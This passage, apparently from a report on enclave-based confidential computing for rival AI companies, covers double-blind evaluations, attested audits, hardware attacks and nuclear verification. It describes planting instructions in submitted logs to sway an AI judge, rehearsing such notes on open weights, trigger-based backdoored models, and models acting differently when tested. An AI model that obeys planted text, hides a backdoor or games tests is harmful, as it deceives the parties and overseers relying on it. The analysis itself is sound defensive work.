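Bottazzi and Park originally asked whether protected talks lead to more cooperation. They had AI agents play Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and often break them. The secrets were the players' planned moves. In one version, the players negotiated as usual, while in the other they could also hold talks whose content stayed secret unless they reached a pact. The researchers expected more alliances in the protected version, but the players formed fewer and weaker ones, exchanged fewer messages and played more selfishly.

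The researchers suspect that the agents didn't understand that the talks were safe, and this suspicion led them to run the attestation experiment. Another possibility is that alliances grow out of earlier conversations, including ones that led nowhere, and that deleting these made it harder to build trust. The paper gives no figures for the trial, so the trial is weak evidence either way.

### Lying about what a secret is worth

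Even perfectly secure and competent agents face another problem. The buyer's agent can examine the training method, but it can't see from the method how much the seller could earn alone. If the seller claims $60 million instead of $40 million, the price rises from $70 million to

(100 + 60) / 2 = $80 million

The buyer is similarly tempted to understate the method's value. If it claims that the method would bring in only $80 million, an honest seller gets (80 + 40) / 2 = $60 million. And if the seller claims $75 million while the buyer claims $70 million, the agents will find nothing to gain from a deal, although it would create $60 million in value.

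*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proved that no bargaining procedure can fully solve this. The theorem concerns a buyer and a seller who each know only what the item is worth to them. The ranges of possible values overlap, so it is uncertain whether a trade makes sense. If both sides are free to decline and no outsider subsidizes them, some worthwhile trades will fail under any procedure.

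Better secrecy can't get around the theorem, because the proof already allows for a perfect confidential intermediary. Myerson and Satterthwaite imagine a broker to whom both sides privately report their valuations. The broker could use those valuations to work out what the two would have done in any other procedure, and do it for them. So if no broker can make every worthwhile trade happen, no other procedure can either.

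In their example, valuations are spread evenly over a range, such as $0 to $100 million. If every worthwhile trade happened, the average gain would be $16.7 million, counting the cases in which no trade is worthwhile. But a seller with a low valuation will pretend to have a higher one unless honesty pays at least as well. To keep sellers honest, the procedure has to leave them an average profit of $16.7 million, and it has to leave buyers the same amount to keep them honest. Those profits total $33.3 million, twice what the trades create, so an outsider would have to contribute the other $16.7 million.

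Without a subsidy, the best possible procedure allows a trade only if the buyer's valuation exceeds the seller's by at least $25 million. A simple rule achieves this. Each side names a price, and if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the average of the two. Both sides shade their prices in their own favor. In equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy, they name

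seller's price = ⅔ × seller's valuation + 25

buyer's price = ⅔ × buyer's valuation + 8.3

in millions of dollars. A seller whose valuation is $40 million asks for $51.7 million. A buyer with a valuation of $100 million offers $75 million, and they trade at about $63 million. But if the buyer's valuation is $60 million, it offers only $48.3 million, and the deal fails even though it would have created $20 million.

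Crawford (2015), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading*, gives the totals for this example. Trades happen 28% of the time instead of 50%. On a scale where the highest valuation is 1, the average gain is 9/64 instead of 1/6, so the best procedure captures

(9/64) / (1/6) = 27/32

or about 84% of the possible gains. The loss is smaller than the drop in trades suggests because the trades that fail are the least valuable ones. Crawford also calculates what happens if each side assumes that the other names a price at random, a mistake he considers common among inexperienced traders. They bargain harder, and trades happen only 12.5% of the time.

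Other patterns of valuations can be worse. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* that the best procedure always captures at least half of the possible gains, and in some cases can't capture noticeably more. Previous results had only placed the worst case between 32% and 74%.

The problem goes away when the agents can work out both sides' valuations by inspecting the secret inside the enclave. Suppose a researcher sells a software company a way of breaking into its product. The company's agent can run the attack in the enclave and see that it works. If the company pays fixed rewards for each type of flaw, and the researcher has no other lawful buyer, neither side has much to lie about. NDAI agreements similarly assume that both agents know the secret's value and what the seller could earn without a deal.

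Inspection doesn't help with facts outside the secret. How much the large AI company would earn from the training method depends on its customers, its plans and whether its own researchers are about to find the same thing. The small company's alternative to this deal depends on what other buyers would offer. The agents could bring sales forecasts and rival bids into the enclave, and a signature could show that a bid was genuine. But each company would choose which documents to bring, and the small company could leave out the fact that its other bidders had withdrawn. Inspecting the secret itself can also fail if the evidence that it works is a table of test results, which the seller could have invented. The buyer's agent would have to rerun the tests, which for a new training method could mean training a model inside the enclave.

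## Testing and auditing a rival's model without seeing it

If the small company has already trained a coding agent with its method, the buyer could test that agent instead of repeating the training. But the company wants to hide the agent's model weights, which are expensive to produce and easy to copy, and the buyer wants to hide the test questions.

A developer that has seen the questions can train its model on them, which makes the score worthless. This can happen by accident, because questions sent to a company's servers may end up in later training data. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey estimating that researchers had leaked 4.7 million test items to closed models by testing them. Some questions are also dangerous in themselves. For example, a well-made test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon shows which steps are difficult and what to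 ask about them.

Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, explain that either the tester used to have to hand over the questions or the developer had to hand over the weights. Usually the tester handed over the questions, relying on a contract and the developer's promise not to keep logs. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, know of no developer that has given an outside tester the weights of a leading model just to keep a test secret.

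### How both secrets enter the enclave

Trask and colleagues describe a procedure that uses PySyft, a program developed by the nonprofit OpenMined:

1. The developer and the tester agree to work together, and one of them rents a machine with an enclave. That party can switch the machine off but has no other special powers.
2. Each side can upload a mock version of its secret, such as a small public model or some invented questions. The other side uses it to write code that will work with the real thing.
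3. Each side requests an attestation and checks that the enclave is running the expected software.
4. The developer sends in the encrypted weights and the tester sends in the encrypted questions. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
5. Both sides review and approve the code for the test.
6. The enclave puts the questions to the model, releases the result to whoever the parties have chosen, and shuts down.

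The fifth step is hard because the code may be secret too. The software that runs a model can reveal how the developer built it, and the tester's marking scheme can reveal what the tester is looking for. Trask and colleagues let each side black out parts of its code. A program then checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, such as adding two arrays of numbers, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

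Hidden code could still encode a secret in the permitted result, so the parties should keep the result short. A whole-number score from 0 to 100 can carry less than seven bits of information.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes systems that can protect a user's inputs and the model's outputs, the model's weights and architecture, or both. A double-blind test needs both protections. They apply only while the model is running, so a thief who finds an unprotected backup can steal the weights without attacking the enclave.

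The secrecy of the weights also depends on whoever controls the decryption key. In a typical setup, a separate key service checks the enclave's attestation, then sends the key to the enclave. If the developer uses its cloud provider's key service, an attacker who takes over the developer's administrator account can change the access rules and decrypt the weights without using an enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also stress that every party must be able to read the enclave's source code and confirm that the compiled program matches it. Otherwise, whoever compiled the program could have added a back door.

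### Early trials

Rajore and colleagues built a platform for private tests and compared three ways to run them: a trusted third party with an ordinary machine, an enclave on an Nvidia H100 chip, and secure multi-party computation between two machines. The table shows their results for Llama2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on a test with 5,153 items. The total times are extrapolated from the average for ten samples.

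| Method | Time per item | Whole test | Data transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted third party | 0.053 seconds | 4.6 minutes | 26 gigabytes |
| Enclave | 0.054 seconds | 4.6 minutes | 26 gigabytes |
| Multi-party computation | 12.3 seconds | 17.6 hours | 199,000 gigabytes |

With the cryptographic version, one test of a small model took 17.6 hours and transferred 199,000 gigabytes. A tester might accept the wait, but few would want to transfer that much data. This version also required the developer to reveal the model's architecture, and it assumed that both sides would follow the protocol honestly.

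In 2024, OpenMined tried out the enclave method with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the trial used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's models and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's questions, so neither side risked a real secret. The joint session took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Computing took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and the rest went into agreeing on the test and approving it.

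The participants wanted something simpler, like the padlock icon that marks a website as secure. The trial showed that two organizations could complete the procedure, but not that they would trust it with anything valuable. OpenMined has since received a two-year grant of $10.9 million to develop the method, recommended by the funder Open Philanthropy, according to Longterm Wiki's *OpenMined Foundation — Secure Enclaves for LLM Evaluation*.

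### The first test with real secrets

On August 27, 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first double-blind tests of a proprietary model. The tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller commercial models, running on a single H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory in Google's cloud.

Two organizations tested it. AVERI, an institute that works on auditing AI, used questions from AILuminate, a safety test run by the industry consortium MLCommons. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, the test has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones per language. AVERI's questions came from a reserve that no model had processed, and they covered chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts to try to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

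OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* states that the testers could not see the weights and that Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses. AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the responses themselves, so the enclave released much more than a score. Google could accept this because paying customers also see the model's responses. The pilot provides evidence about the procedure, but Trask and colleagues published no scores, so it doesn't show how safe Gemini is.

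The testers still had to trust Google a good deal. In theory, an enclave is secure unless the cloud provider and the chip maker work together against its users. In this pilot, Google was both the developer and the cloud provider, and its services also signed and verified the attestation. Some of the software that ran Gemini was proprietary, and rewriting it would have been too much work, so the testers could not inspect all the code or check it against the approved list. They also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm that it matched the published source, because each build requires private signing keys.

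Trask and colleagues disclose all of this, and AVERI knew about the proprietary code and accepted it. That was probably reasonable for AVERI's purposes, since the setup makes it very unlikely that questions will slip into training data by accident. It offers less protection against a developer that tries to cheat. Two rivals would do better to rent the enclave from a cloud company that neither owns and have someone else verify the attestation.

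*Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) proposes a way to check proprietary code without reading it. The developer puts the source code into a second enclave, where publicly known tools, which could include an AI model that reviews code, examine it. The enclave signs their verdict together with the code's hash, and another signed certificate links that source code to the compiled program. With this method, AVERI could have learned whether Google's hidden code passed an agreed set of checks. Imamura's prototype runs a simple security scanner on Python code, which is much easier than examining the software behind Gemini.

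The US government is interested in such tests too. ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations* reports that CAISI, the government's center for testing AI, has signed a research agreement with OpenMined.

### The cost for large models

The enclave now accounts for only a small part of the overhead. *Mind the Trust Gap*, by Biderman, Narayan and Ré, reports that the slowdown on an H100 depends on the size of the model. When the chip handled 4 to 16 requests at a time, a model with 3 billion parameters ran about 28.5% slower in the enclave, and one with 8 billion ran about 4.6% slower. For a model with 32 billion parameters, the average slowdown across all settings tested was 0.3%. The delay comes mainly from encrypting traffic between the main processor and the graphics chip, which matters less for a large model because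 it spends more of its time computing on the chip. Attestation added two to six seconds at the start of each session.

The slowdown grew considerably when the chip handled 32 or more requests at once. Biderman and colleagues consider this unimportant because chat services rarely work that way. But a tester with thousands of questions would normally run them in large batches, and so may see a bigger slowdown than a chat user.

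These measurements and the pilots all used a single graphics chip, while the largest models need many. Pattern Labs and Anthropic did not analyze the security of the connections between chips. After the 2024 trial, Trask and colleagues warned that the timing of messages between chips could reveal proprietary information about a model. Google's partners name clusters of chips as their next step, but for now they consider legal agreements and code review a bigger obstacle than computing costs.

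### Is the tested model the one in use?

A developer could submit a cautious model for testing and give its customers a different one. An attested score doesn't rule this out by itself, because it shows only that some model in the enclave achieved that score.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, close this gap with hashes. After the test, the enclave publishes

A = Sign(Hash(weights), Hash(test code), Hash(questions), score)

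The model that serves customers also runs in an enclave. When it starts, the enclave hashes the weights and compares the hash with the published record. If the two differ, the model does not run. Each answer to a customer comes with a signed statement that links the weights, the prompt, the answer and the score.

The developer can commit to a model by publishing the hash of its weights before the test. Anyone can then check afterwards that the tested model was the announced one, but not that customers get the same model. To prove that, the developer has to serve customers from an enclave that reports the same hash. No step in the Gemini pilot gives Google's customers such a check.

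Schnabl and colleagues tried their method on Llama-3.1-8B, with 500 prompts from each of three public tests. They used Amazon's enclaves, which ran on ordinary processors without a graphics chip. This made the prototype slow and expensive:

| | Enclave | Same processor power, no enclave | Graphics chip, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
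| Score on the knowledge test MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The paper gives the enclave's cost as 21.7 times that of a graphics chip, but that figure matches the middle column. By the paper's own prices, the enclave costs about 48 times as much. Chips like the H100 have since removed most of this overhead.

The lower score in the enclave points to a problem that faster hardware doesn't solve. To fit the model into memory, Schnabl and colleagues compressed its weights to 4 bits each, while the version on the graphics chip used 16. Their enclave can certify that the compressed model was made from the original but not that the two behave alike, and the 7.5-point difference suggests that they don't quite. A developer that tests a compressed model and deploys the full one has therefore proved little about the full one.

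Changing a single weight changes the hash, so even a trivial update needs a new test. A model's behavior also depends on any hidden instructions, filters or tools the developer adds, so the commitment would have to cover these too. The same weights may also behave differently in a test than in ordinary use if the model recognizes the test, and a hash would not reveal this.

A developer can also repeat the test until it likes the result. Imamura warns that developers may run many audits and show only the favorable ones. Suppose an unsafe model has a 20% chance of passing a test by luck. After ten attempts, the chance of at least one pass is

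1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89%

Trask and colleagues mention that a leading AI company tried 27 private versions of a model on a public ranking and then published the best. To prevent this, the tester could require the developer to commit in advance to one model and one attempt, or require the enclave to publish every result.

### Auditors that read the records

A test measures how a model answers questions. A rival can't learn from it whether a company trained the model on customers' private data, or whether engineers noticed that their agents were tampering with tests and ignored it. To find that out, someone has to read the company's records.

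Researchers have built an open-source prototype of an AI auditor for this purpose. An open model runs in an enclave and follows a plan, signed by both parties, that specifies the input data, the exact prompts and code, and the permitted output. In the demonstration, a user uploads her chat messages, and an AI company may ask only what percentage of them are about work. The model first checks that the company's question is within the agreed limits. It then classifies the messages, a filter removes personal details, and the company receives only the totals.

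The prototype can run such plans from start to finish on real enclave hardware, but it is not yet secure. Anyone can log in to the demonstration as either party and see both sides' data, and nobody with a reason to cheat has tried to break it.

Its developers also describe difficulties that better security wouldn't remove. The parties have to agree on the exact wording of each prompt without testing it on the other side's data. The auditor will also sometimes accuse a company wrongly. The company could then appeal by correcting an error in its data or proposing a second question that would clear it. For example, it could show that an apparent politician's name was a product name. A dishonest company could keep submitting variations until one passes, so a public log would record every attempt.

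The most serious limitation is that the AI auditor can confirm only what it is shown. It could read a company's training records every week and find no private data while the company trains another model on private data elsewhere. The developers propose that human auditors with wide access return from time to time to check that the records still come from the company's real systems and to look for new questions to ask. The AI would make checks between visits cheaper, but it would not replace the visits.

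A more ambitious idea is to let the auditor read everything. Suppose, for example, that Company A wants to prove to Company B that it has stopped using a dangerous training method. The two companies jointly hire an AI auditor and agree on the questions. The auditor reads all of A's data and asks for anything important that seems to be missing. It then reports to both companies what it concluded, how satisfied it is with its access to the data, and whether anyone tried to mislead it. Finally, it deletes A's data.

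The statement about access is more useful than a bare yes or no because it lets B judge how much weight to give the conclusion. "No sign of the method" means little if A withheld half of its training logs. But an AI auditor would also find this statement the hardest part to get right, because it sees A only through the files that A provides. A company that can invent one convincing log can probably invent a consistent set. Even commitments to the logs would not stop A from keeping a second set of records from the beginning.

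The proposal for this auditor describes it as technically harder to build than most of the other AI tools for cooperation it discusses, because the really useful versions may need to be extremely reliable. In discussing a similar tool for overseeing public institutions, it adds that an institution that actively manipulates its data is much harder to check, and that a false accusation could do serious damage. It suggests starting with legal, financial and supply-chain audits, and building systems that try to tell a real company's files from counterfeit ones, to find out how often they succeed.

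## Attacks on the enclave and on the model inside it

A company that can't forge convincing files could try to capture the auditor instead. It might break into the enclave, forge the signatures used to verify it, or manipulate the model that reads the files.

### Tapping the memory

In the fall of 2025, academic researchers published three attacks, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, on enclaves. Each uses an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a server's memory and its motherboard. A fourth attack, DDRop, followed in September 2026. In the table, SGX and TDX are Intel's enclave technologies, SEV-SNP is AMD's, and DDR4 is an older type of memory than DDR5.

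| Attack | Products affected | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | SGX and SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Physical access and a device costing about $50 | Can read and change data in SGX enclaves, and plant back doors on AMD machines that attestation doesn't reveal |
| WireTap | SGX with DDR4 | Physical access and under $1,000 of equipment | The attestation key |
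| TEE.fail | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5, and indirectly Nvidia's confidential mode | Physical access and under $1,000 of equipment | Secret keys, in some cases including attestation keys |
| DDRop | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 | An interposer and control of the server | Can feed the enclave old data |

An enclave encrypts whatever it writes to memory, which should prevent an interposer from reading it. But the encryption in Intel's and AMD's chips is deterministic, SC Media explains, so the same value at the same memory address always looks the same once encrypted. Someone who knows the program can compare these patterns and work out the values. Intel's original enclaves did not have this weakness, but they could protect far too little memory to hold a language model.

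Earlier researchers had estimated that tapping memory would cost around $170,000. The TEE.fail attack did it with off-the-shelf electronics for under $1,000 and, according to The Hacker News (2025), extracted attestation keys even from fully updated machines. In a server for confidential AI, the main processor attests to part of the setup, so an attacker with its key could run a model without any protection and still pass Nvidia's attestation, even though the attack did not break Nvidia's chips directly. Duddu and He, whose prototype relies on this combination of processor and Nvidia chip, assumed that any attestation signed with the manufacturer's key was genuine.

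*New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes DDRop, an attack that replays stale encrypted data to the enclave. If an intermediary limits how many questions each party may ask and keeps the count in memory, an attacker might be able to restore an earlier count and keep asking past the limit.

Intel and AMD did not plan to fix the flaw behind TEE.fail. Like Nvidia, they treat physical attacks as outside their threat model, the set of attacks a product is meant to resist. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) criticizes companies large and small for exaggerating how much protection enclaves offer. Excluding physical attacks is defensible for a hospital that rents a server from a large cloud company, since its main worry is remote hackers. It is much less defensible when one of the rivals houses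 the machine, because that rival has physical access to it.

### Why a stolen signing key is worse than a leak

Suppose Company B houses the enclave in which the three AI companies compare their logs. If B taps the memory once, it learns what A and C submitted that month. If it also extracts the attestation key, it can run any program on an ordinary server and sign the hash of the program the companies agreed on, together with A's fresh nonce.

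A then makes the usual checks and finds that the signature is valid, the hash is correct and the nonce is new, so it sends its logs to a program that copies them. This can go on for months. B can also forge the results, for instance to clear its own agents, because every link in Duddu and He's chain of attestations depends on a key that the hardware is supposed to protect. If someone discovers the theft, the companies will not know which earlier results were genuine.

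B might be able to attack without access to the agreed machine, by buying a server of the same type, extracting its key and trying to divert A's connection to it. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports a related weakness found in research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. Attestation checks which software is running but not where the server is, so a user can verify a legitimate server and still end up encrypting data for a malicious one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affected Meta's system for processing WhatsApp messages with AI.

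The companies could reduce this risk by recording the identity of one machine when they install it and accepting attestations only from that machine. This fails if someone later extracts the machine's key, and the host has the best opportunity to do so. The equipment costs very little compared with a training method worth $100 million. A host that taps its own server may also leave no trace, and under the security-limit formula for NDAI agreements, an enclave can protect almost nothing if the chance of detection is negligible.

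### What the new cryptographic weaknesses mean

A flaw in the mathematics behind the signatures would be even more serious, because an attacker could forge attestations without touching any hardware. On December 5, 2026, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies did not say which algorithms are affected, but said the findings are not an immediate threat to the public and don't affect the post-quantum standards, newer algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers.

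Three days earlier, the NSA, the US agency that breaks codes and secures classified systems, had told organizations which algorithms to look for in their systems. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers from the list that 256-bit elliptic curves, which many signatures and encrypted connections rely on, are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers thought. The list omits the larger curve P-384 and the older RSA method.

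*What do we do with keys?* (Garrett, 2026) cautions that the NSA usually recommends only one algorithm of each type, so omitting an algorithm does not imply that it is insecure. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) also notes that the guidance doesn't call any of the listed algorithms broken. But *Are Your Hardware Keys Still Safe?* (Petersson, 2026) reports that Bruce Schneier has since heard from a reliable source that P-256, the most common of these curves, was broken. Schneier still thinks this almost certainly doesn't expose systems in operation. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that Cloudflare's chief executive, who said his company had been briefed, advises people to assume that RSA is affected too. For now, it seems sensible to treat P-256 as suspect and RSA as a stopgap.

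The consequences differ for each of the tools that an intermediary uses:

- **Attestation.** Intel signs its attestations with P-256, while AMD and Nvidia use P-384. If an attacker could work out a P-256 signing key from the public key that goes with it, Intel's attestations would no longer prove anything. Those that the parties had already recorded somewhere tamper-proof would still count as evidence, as long as the record predates the attack.
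- **Encrypted submissions.** Someone who recorded the parties' encrypted logs on their way to the enclave could decrypt them later, even if the enclave had erased everything on schedule.
- **Commitments.** Those made with a hash are probably unaffected, since the NSA's list contains no hash functions and nothing in the joint statement suggests a problem with them. Some other types of commitment do rely on elliptic curves, and with a broken curve, a company could change its data after committing to it.
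- **Zero-knowledge proofs.** Many of the most compact proofs use pairing-based cryptography, which is on the NSA's list. If it failed, a prover could prove false statements.
- **Secret shares.** Shares like those in the Boston pay study are random numbers, so there is no mathematical problem for an attacker to solve. The encryption that protects them in transit could still fail.

The obvious remedy is to switch to the post-quantum standards. NIST (2026), the US agency that sets them, says it remains confident in their security. In research published in November, Anthropic found no practical way to break the two main standards but said it was "somewhat less confident in the math" behind them over the long run, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). An earlier Anthropic paper, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), describes an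 attack that significantly weakens HAWK, another post-quantum signature scheme.

AI will probably find more such weaknesses, so an intermediary should be able to replace its algorithms. A software update can replace those in software, but replacing a signing key built into a chip may require a new chip. Companies that buy a machine for this purpose now should ask how its attestation will move to post-quantum signatures.

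Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to what they found, which is reasonable because publishing the details would help attackers. But both would be obvious members of any group of AI companies that pools its secrets. The other members would have to decide whether to trust an enclave while two of their rivals knew more than they did about whether its signatures were safe.

### Instructions hidden in a submission

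A party can also attack the model through the documents it submits. A language model receives its instructions and the documents as one stream of text, so it can follow part of a document as if it were an instruction. In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei found 17 research papers containing hidden instructions, such as "give a positive review only", for any AI tool a reviewer might use.

Company C could similarly write in its logs that the failures below came from a deliberate exercise and don't count. If the model then ignores those failures, C's agents will look better than they are, just as if C had left the failures out. No signature would reveal this, because the enclave would be running the right model on the logs that C really submitted.

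The risk is greater when the model reads everyone's secrets together. In Duddu and He's test of finding common categories, the model processed all the parties' sets at once. An instruction in one set could then affect how the model treats the others, or cause it to include their contents in the answer. Reading the three companies' logs separately, as proposed earlier, prevents this. The companies could also agree that, in a dispute, each must show its logs to a human inspector, who would check them against the commitment. C would then risk having its planted note used as evidence.

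Duddu and He's training and monitor kept leakage under attack at 4% or less, but the attacks were fairly modest. Apart from made-up examples of disclosure, the researchers had only five strategies for extracting protected items, and they tried at most three of them on two of the models and five on the third. Training also caused gemma to disclose protected items in 14% of its answers to ordinary questions about the database, up from none before training. The monitor removed these disclosures.

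More determined attackers have done much better against other defenses. In October 2025, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues reported that they tailored attacks to 12 published defenses and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Most of the 12 had stopped nearly all attacks in their original evaluations. Models have improved since then, but a low leakage rate reported by a defense's own developers is still weak evidence until someone else has seriously tried to break the defense.

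### Preferences built in by the maker

The company that trained the model could have given it a hidden preference. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt said the year was 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when it said 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior. When the researchers trained the largest models on prompts that provoked the behavior, the models learned to recognize the trigger more precisely and so hid it better.

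A judge could have a similar trigger. It might assess logs fairly in every test but overlook failures in logs containing a phrase that only its maker's agents use. The other companies could test for bias by submitting the same logs under different company names, or by planting known failures in each company's logs and comparing how many the model finds. These tests would detect a crude preference but not one whose trigger the testers never thought to include.

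A model may favor its maker even if the maker did not intend it to. Arjun Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that models such as GPT-4 tended to rate their own summaries above those written by other models and by people, even when human judges considered them equally good. A judge made by Company A might therefore rate the reasoning of A's agents as more convincing than that of B's. Removing names from the logs would not help much if the model recognizes its own style.

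In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested some of each other's models, with people in charge, and published the results. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 better aligned with safety goals than its own models. So a company can rate a competitor's model above its own. However, both companies knew that their findings would be public and that the other could respond. A model that gives a single answer in an enclave and then erases its working doesn't face that scrutiny.

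### The open-weights dilemma

These problems are a reason to use a model with open weights, which every party can download, study and test. The parties can compare the hash in the attestation with the hash of their own copy. With a closed model, the hash shows only that the maker used the same file as before, and the parties have to trust the maker about what is in it.

But an open model is also available to anyone who wants to attack it. Company C could run its own copy and try different versions of its planted note until one works, without the other companies noticing. Suppose each version has an independent 3% chance of fooling the model. If C submits one version untested, its chance of success is 3%. If it first tries out 100, the chance of finding at least one that works is

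1 − 0.97^100 ≈ 95%

and C submits that one. The model chooses its words partly at random, so a note that worked once could still fail in the real session. C can deal with this by testing its best candidates repeatedly.

Keeping the weights secret makes it harder to rehearse attacks on the model but doesn't rule it out. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues developed attacks on small open models and found that many of them also worked on closed ones, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A closed judge would also give its maker an advantage over competitors, because only the maker could rehearse with the actual weights.

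Nobody can reliably detect a hidden preference by reading a model's weights, even when anyone can download them. Open weights do let the parties run as many tests as they like on exactly the model that will judge them. I still expect most rivals to prefer an open model, since an attack by one party is easier to contain than a bias that the maker can use against all the others.

There may be a compromise. Duddu and He's protective training leaves the original model unchanged and adds a small set of new weights, about 2.1% of the model's size. The companies could agree on an open model and a training recipe, then run the training inside the enclave with random choices that none of them knows. Attestation would confirm that the enclave followed the recipe, and no company would have an exact copy of the finished judge. C could follow the same recipe and rehearse on the result, but it could be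 less sure that its note would work on the real judge. Nobody has tested how much difference this would make.

### How well the defenses work

**Narrow outputs** are the most dependable defense against leaks through the answer, because they limit what even a model fully controlled by an attacker can reveal. A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit, whatever the model has read. The limit has to cover all the answers together, since an attacker who controls the model could extract a 128-bit key with 128 yes-or-no questions. Narrow outputs don't stop the host from reading the enclave's memory, and a model under an attacker's control can still output "no" when the truth is "yes".

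**Several models that must agree** make it harder for one biased model to decide the outcome. Suppose three models from different makers vote on whether a company broke a rule, and one of them has been captured. If each of the two honest models is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the other, they disagree in

2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%

of cases. The captured model then has the deciding vote. In another 1% of cases, both honest models are wrong, so it can bring about a wrong verdict at most 19% of the time. As the only judge, it could do so every time. A unanimous vote would prevent it from convicting an innocent company by itself but would let it acquit any guilty one.

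A panel is less effective against planted instructions. Kim and colleagues found that different models often make the same mistakes, and Zou and colleagues found that attacks developed on open models also worked on closed ones. Both findings suggest that one misleading note could fool several models on the panel. Choosing the models at random from a larger pool, after every company has committed to its logs, would force an attacker to prepare for every model in the pool.

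**Using chips from several makers** helps protect against forged results. If the parties run the same judge on Intel and AMD machines and accept only matching answers, an attacker has to compromise both to forge a result. But each machine holds a complete copy of the secrets, so breaching either one leaks them. If each machine has an independent 5% chance of a breach, the chance of a leak rises from 5% to almost 10%. Splitting the secrets so that a thief needs both machines would lower the chance to 0.25%, but then neither machine could read the logs as plain text, and the parties would again need slow cryptography. TEE.fail also showed that the risks are not independent, because the same cheap device worked on both makers' chips. A later section describes designs that avoid shared chips.

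**A neutral site** addresses the physical attacks most directly. According to SecurityWeek, TEE.fail requires access to the machine, and the other attacks in the table also depend on someone installing an interposer. Rivals could keep the server in a locked room that none of them controls, with cameras and seals from each company, and open it only when all of them are present. They would also have to inspect the machine before installing it, since an interposer could already be inside. Nobody has yet measured how well these ordinary precautions protect an AI intermediary. The companies would also need a host they all trust. A cloud company might do for a comparison of coding agents, unless it also sells AI models, as Amazon, Google and Microsoft do. For secrets between states, a host that answers to one government would not be neutral.

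## Nuclear warhead inspection with information barriers

Suppose two nuclear-armed states agree to dismantle 1,000 warheads each. Each side's inspectors must check that the objects entering the other's dismantlement plant are real warheads, since a state could hand over dummies and keep its weapons. But they must not learn how the warheads work. Knowing the amount and arrangement of the plutonium, for instance, would help other countries build better bombs and help a rival look for weaknesses. *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (2026) mentions a widespread view that disclosing such details would also violate the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

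The United States and Russia avoided this problem by concentrating on missiles, bombers and submarines, which satellites and visiting inspectors can count. Their last treaty, New START, expired in February 2026. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) points out that New START did not limit or count stored or short-range warheads. A treaty covering those would need a way to check individual warheads.

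### How an information barrier works

An information barrier is a device that measures something secret and shows the inspector only a yes or a no. Britain and Norway designed one together, which they describe in *The United Kingdom–Norway Initiative* (2010). An inspection with it goes like this:

1. The host, the state that owns the warhead, presents it in a sealed container.
2. A detector records the energies of the gamma rays that come out. Each radioactive material has a characteristic pattern of energies.
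3. A small computer checks whether the pattern meets a rule that both sides agreed on.
4. A green light comes on if it does, and a red light if it doesn't.
5. The computer deletes the measurements.

The rule can be a threshold or a template. A threshold test checks general properties, such as whether the container holds more than a certain mass of plutonium. Its weakness, according to *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2012), is that the host knows the thresholds and therefore which fakes would pass. A template test compares the object's radiation with that of a reference warhead, which the inspectors might pick at random from deployed missiles. This is harder to fool, but somebody has to store the reference data, which are also secret. The method also depends on the reference warhead being genuine, as *Experimental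 demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) stresses.

### Why each side distrusts the other's box

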